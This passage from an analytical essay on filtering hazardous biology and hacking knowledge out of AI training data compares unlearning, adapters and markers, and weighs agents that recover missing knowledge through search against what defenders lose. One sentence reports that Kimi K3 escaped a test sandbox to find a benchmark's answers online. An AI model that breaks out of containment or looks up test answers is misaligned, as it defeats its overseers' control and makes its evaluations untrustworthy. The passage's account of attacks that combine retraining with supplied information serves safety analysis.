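| Unlearning | From a copy made beforehand | Restore the knowledge with brief further training |
| Gradient routing or masking | From a copy that keeps the reserved weights | Retrain, with more effort than after unlearning |
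| Adapters | The server loads the right adapter | Use only what the base model knows |
| Marker | The server writes the marker | Write the marker |

The marker is therefore unsuitable for open models, and *Mark, Don't Erase* recommends it only as one of several safeguards. For closed models, companies can also restrict access by account. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a selected group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

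O'Brien and colleagues mention another option that fits need-to-know better than any of these. A developer could filter hazardous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database that the model may consult only when working for a trusted user. An operator could then treat the knowledge like any other sensitive file, opening it for one task, recording each reading and clearing the context afterwards, none of which is possible with knowledge in the weights.

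### When an agent can search the web

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when it appears in the context, which is also what makes such a database useful. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had a model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. They asked each question twice, once without the relevant summary in the context and once with it. Filtered models did well when they had the summary. An agent with a search tool could find such a summary.

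No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI tried a similar combination on its open model gpt-oss, whose pretraining data it had already filtered for hazardous biology. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and let it browse the web. The model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. That was in August 2025, though, and the model may have been limited more by its general ability than by the missing knowledge.

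A gap in the weights can still matter for an agent that searches. The summaries in the experiment made the questions trivial even for a non-expert. Real tasks often need many pieces of information that no single page contains. Suppose a task requires ten facts, and an agent has a 90% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding them all is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the agent already knew seven of the ten, it would have to find only three, and its chance of success would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. The filter would have halved that chance even though most searches worked. An agent with large gaps in its knowledge may also not know what to look for, just as the staff at Oak Ridge did not know to ask about water, and it will be worse at telling a correct page from a mistaken one. But it might infer some of the missing facts from harmless ones.

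The gap that filtering leaves in a model's knowledge matters least when one public page contains the whole answer. A person could find that page without an agent, so the agent adds little danger whether or not its training data was filtered. The gap matters most for practical know-how that experts rarely write down, provided the model has not picked it up from the rest of its training.

Filtering also makes an agent easier to monitor. A model can recall a fact from its weights without leaving any trace, but a model that lacks the fact has to search for it, and the operator can log or block the query. Limiting search to approved sites, or switching it off for tasks that don't need it, therefore gives much more protection with a filtered model than with an ordinary one. This works only if the agent stays within those limits. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to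 look for a benchmark's answers online.

An agent with search can recover filtered knowledge even more easily when the subject is hacking. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of known flaws so that others can repair them, and an agent can test an idea on a copy of the program and learn from the error messages. An agent working on biology usually can't test its ideas without a laboratory. Filtering therefore seems more worthwhile for biological and chemical knowledge than for knowledge of cyberattacks.

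### What defenders and researchers lose

Defenders use the same knowledge as attackers. A security team may need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, and Moonshot's data filtering also made K3.1 Pro worse at this defensive work. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and it wants capability to spread gradually.

The security specialist Joshua Saxe goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders gain more from strong models than attackers do, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can test their own software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by older methods, and are unlikely to rely on closed models monitored by the provider when they can retrain open ones.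 Saxe would make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring.

The argument is persuasive for a large company that repairs flaws within days, but weaker for a hospital or small town that takes months to install updates, because an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw. Thinking Machines Lab considers the balance uncertain and favours widening access in stages, starting with vetted defenders and monitored use.

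In biology, fewer people need the hazardous material, but those who do include the scientists who prepare for epidemics. A crude filter could also harm many other people. O'Brien and colleagues discarded more than 8% of pretraining documents to remove a much narrower subject, and they acknowledge that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. They expect better classifiers to discard fewer harmless documents. Even then, it will be hard to decide what to remove, because the same paper can help with both a treatment and a weapon.

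Whoever decides what to filter can also use the filter for other purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment methods, points out that a keyword filter can remove a historical event from a model as easily as a dangerous technique, and that filters based on language models can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who alters public data can also affect models whose developers don't know about the change. Users cannot easily tell whether a gap in a model's knowledge is deliberate, so developers who filter should publish which subjects they removed, even if they have to keep the list of terms secret.
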